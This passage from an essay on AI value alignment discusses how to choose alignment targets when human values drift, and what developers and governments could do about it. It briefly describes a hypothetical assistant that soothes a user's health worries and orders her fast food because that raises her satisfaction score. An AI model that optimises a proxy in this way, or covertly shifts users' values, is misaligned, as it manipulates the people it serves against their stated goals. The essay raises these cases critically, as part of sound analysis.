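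If the system works from the people of 2026, later drift does not change the target. If it starts again with each generation, drift changes the values it starts from, and we might still reject our descendants' idealised wishes. Drift can also affect the idealisation itself. To work out what people would want after developing together for longer, a system has to predict cultural change, in which small accidents can have large effects. Two equally reasonable predictions might therefore produce different targets. Yudkowsky offered the idea as a starting point, not a permanent rule, and Carroll and colleagues note that someone still has to make a moral choice about which preferences are correct.

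Gabriel and Keeling proposed in 2025 that AI should follow whatever principles come out of a fair process. This avoids the need to predict what values people will end up holding. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but replies that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process.

Procedures can handle change, as when democracies amend their laws, but a vote doesn't show whether the voters' values had already drifted. Requiring major changes to win a majority in two votes ten years apart would stop many passing fashions, but not a slow drift that lasted a century. Fair procedures also rely on norms, such as listening to opponents and accepting defeat, that people could lose too.

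A system could instead aim at people's welfare. Pain and loneliness are bad for people under almost any set of values, so changes in values would affect this target less. But much depends on how the system measures welfare. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant finds that she is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health, so it soothes them and orders her fast food. If welfare means satisfaction, the assistant has succeeded, even though it hasn't helped her eat well.

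*Position* (2026) argues that AI should not serve people's combined preferences, because even coherent and widely shared preferences have often led societies into dysfunction and collapse. It proposes that AI should instead meet a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only above that level. Accuracy and honesty would hold fairly steady, but what counts as lawful would change because later generations will write the laws. A society whose values had drifted towards cruelty could make cruelty legal.

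The most stable target would be moral truth, if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The problem is finding out which ones. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how we should approach alignment given the argument that our values are unreliable because of how they evolved. For example, natural selection would have led parents to favour their own children whether or not this was right.

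The same doubt applies to culture. If premise 1 is true, many norms spread because they were useful, which gives us little reason to think they are correct. The end of functional selection might then remove one source of error from moral thinking, although competition for attention could easily replace it with another. Even if an AI system discovered a moral truth, some people would reject it. They would have no way to tell the discovery from a mistake unless the system could convince them with reasons they could check.

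### What developers and governments could do

No single target solves the whole problem, but the targets fail in different ways, so a system could combine several. It might follow instructions in everyday matters, adjust slowly to a community's settled values and refuse to help with a short list of serious wrongs. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because teachers, doctors and friends often help people whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

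Slow updating is the simplest protection against noise. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, as people did on the hardest kidney cases. A single answer misleads an assistant 20% of the time, the majority of five answers 6% of the time, and the majority of fifteen only 0.4% of the time. But slow updating also delays the assistant's response when the person really does change their mind. The majority of fifteen takes about eight new answers to reflect the change, while the majority of five takes about three.

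In the DeepMind model, slow updating causes a more serious problem, because a slow assistant holds its user to older values. If the assistant's update rate λ is ten times smaller and everything else stays at its default, the user's lag grows from 0.08 to 0.44. If the assistant's influence α is also ten times smaller, the lag returns to 0.08. So an assistant that updates slowly should also have less influence on its user.

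Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatically reducing an assistant's influence whenever its user's values no longer fit current conditions. This worked well in their simulation, where the best-fitting values were known. A real system would need some outside sign that a user's values were no longer serving them, and abundance would remove the most obvious signs, such as debt and hunger. Measures of health, friendship and regret might replace them.

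Limits on AI influence don't require anyone to decide which values are right. A government could, for instance, ban covert persuasion or require companies to test whether their assistants change users' moral views. But measuring AI's influence requires knowing what people would have valued without it, which is hard to establish once everyone uses AI. Companies could still randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and check whether their values diverge, but this would miss any influence that all the versions share. Some influence is also welcome, since good tutors change what their students care about.

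Separate communities could provide the missing comparison, especially if they used different AI systems or none. They would also preserve some values that the majority had dropped. The DeepMind model suggests that abundance could make this variety harder to maintain. Suppose two groups would be best served by values of +1 and −1, and influence each other as strongly as experience influences them. They settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. If the influence of experience becomes ten times weaker, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05. Groups would therefore need some distance from one another to stay different. But distance also protects communities that mistreat their members, so people would need a real chance to leave.

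Keeping important decisions reversible would also help. A law that expires after 25 years gives people a chance to reconsider, whereas a genetic change that children inherit may be very hard to undo. Reversibility protects a society well against mistakes it comes to regret, but less well against value drift, because people who lose a value may not regret losing it. A society that had stopped caring about honesty would renew a law that encouraged dishonesty, unless some of its members or neighbours still cared enough to object.
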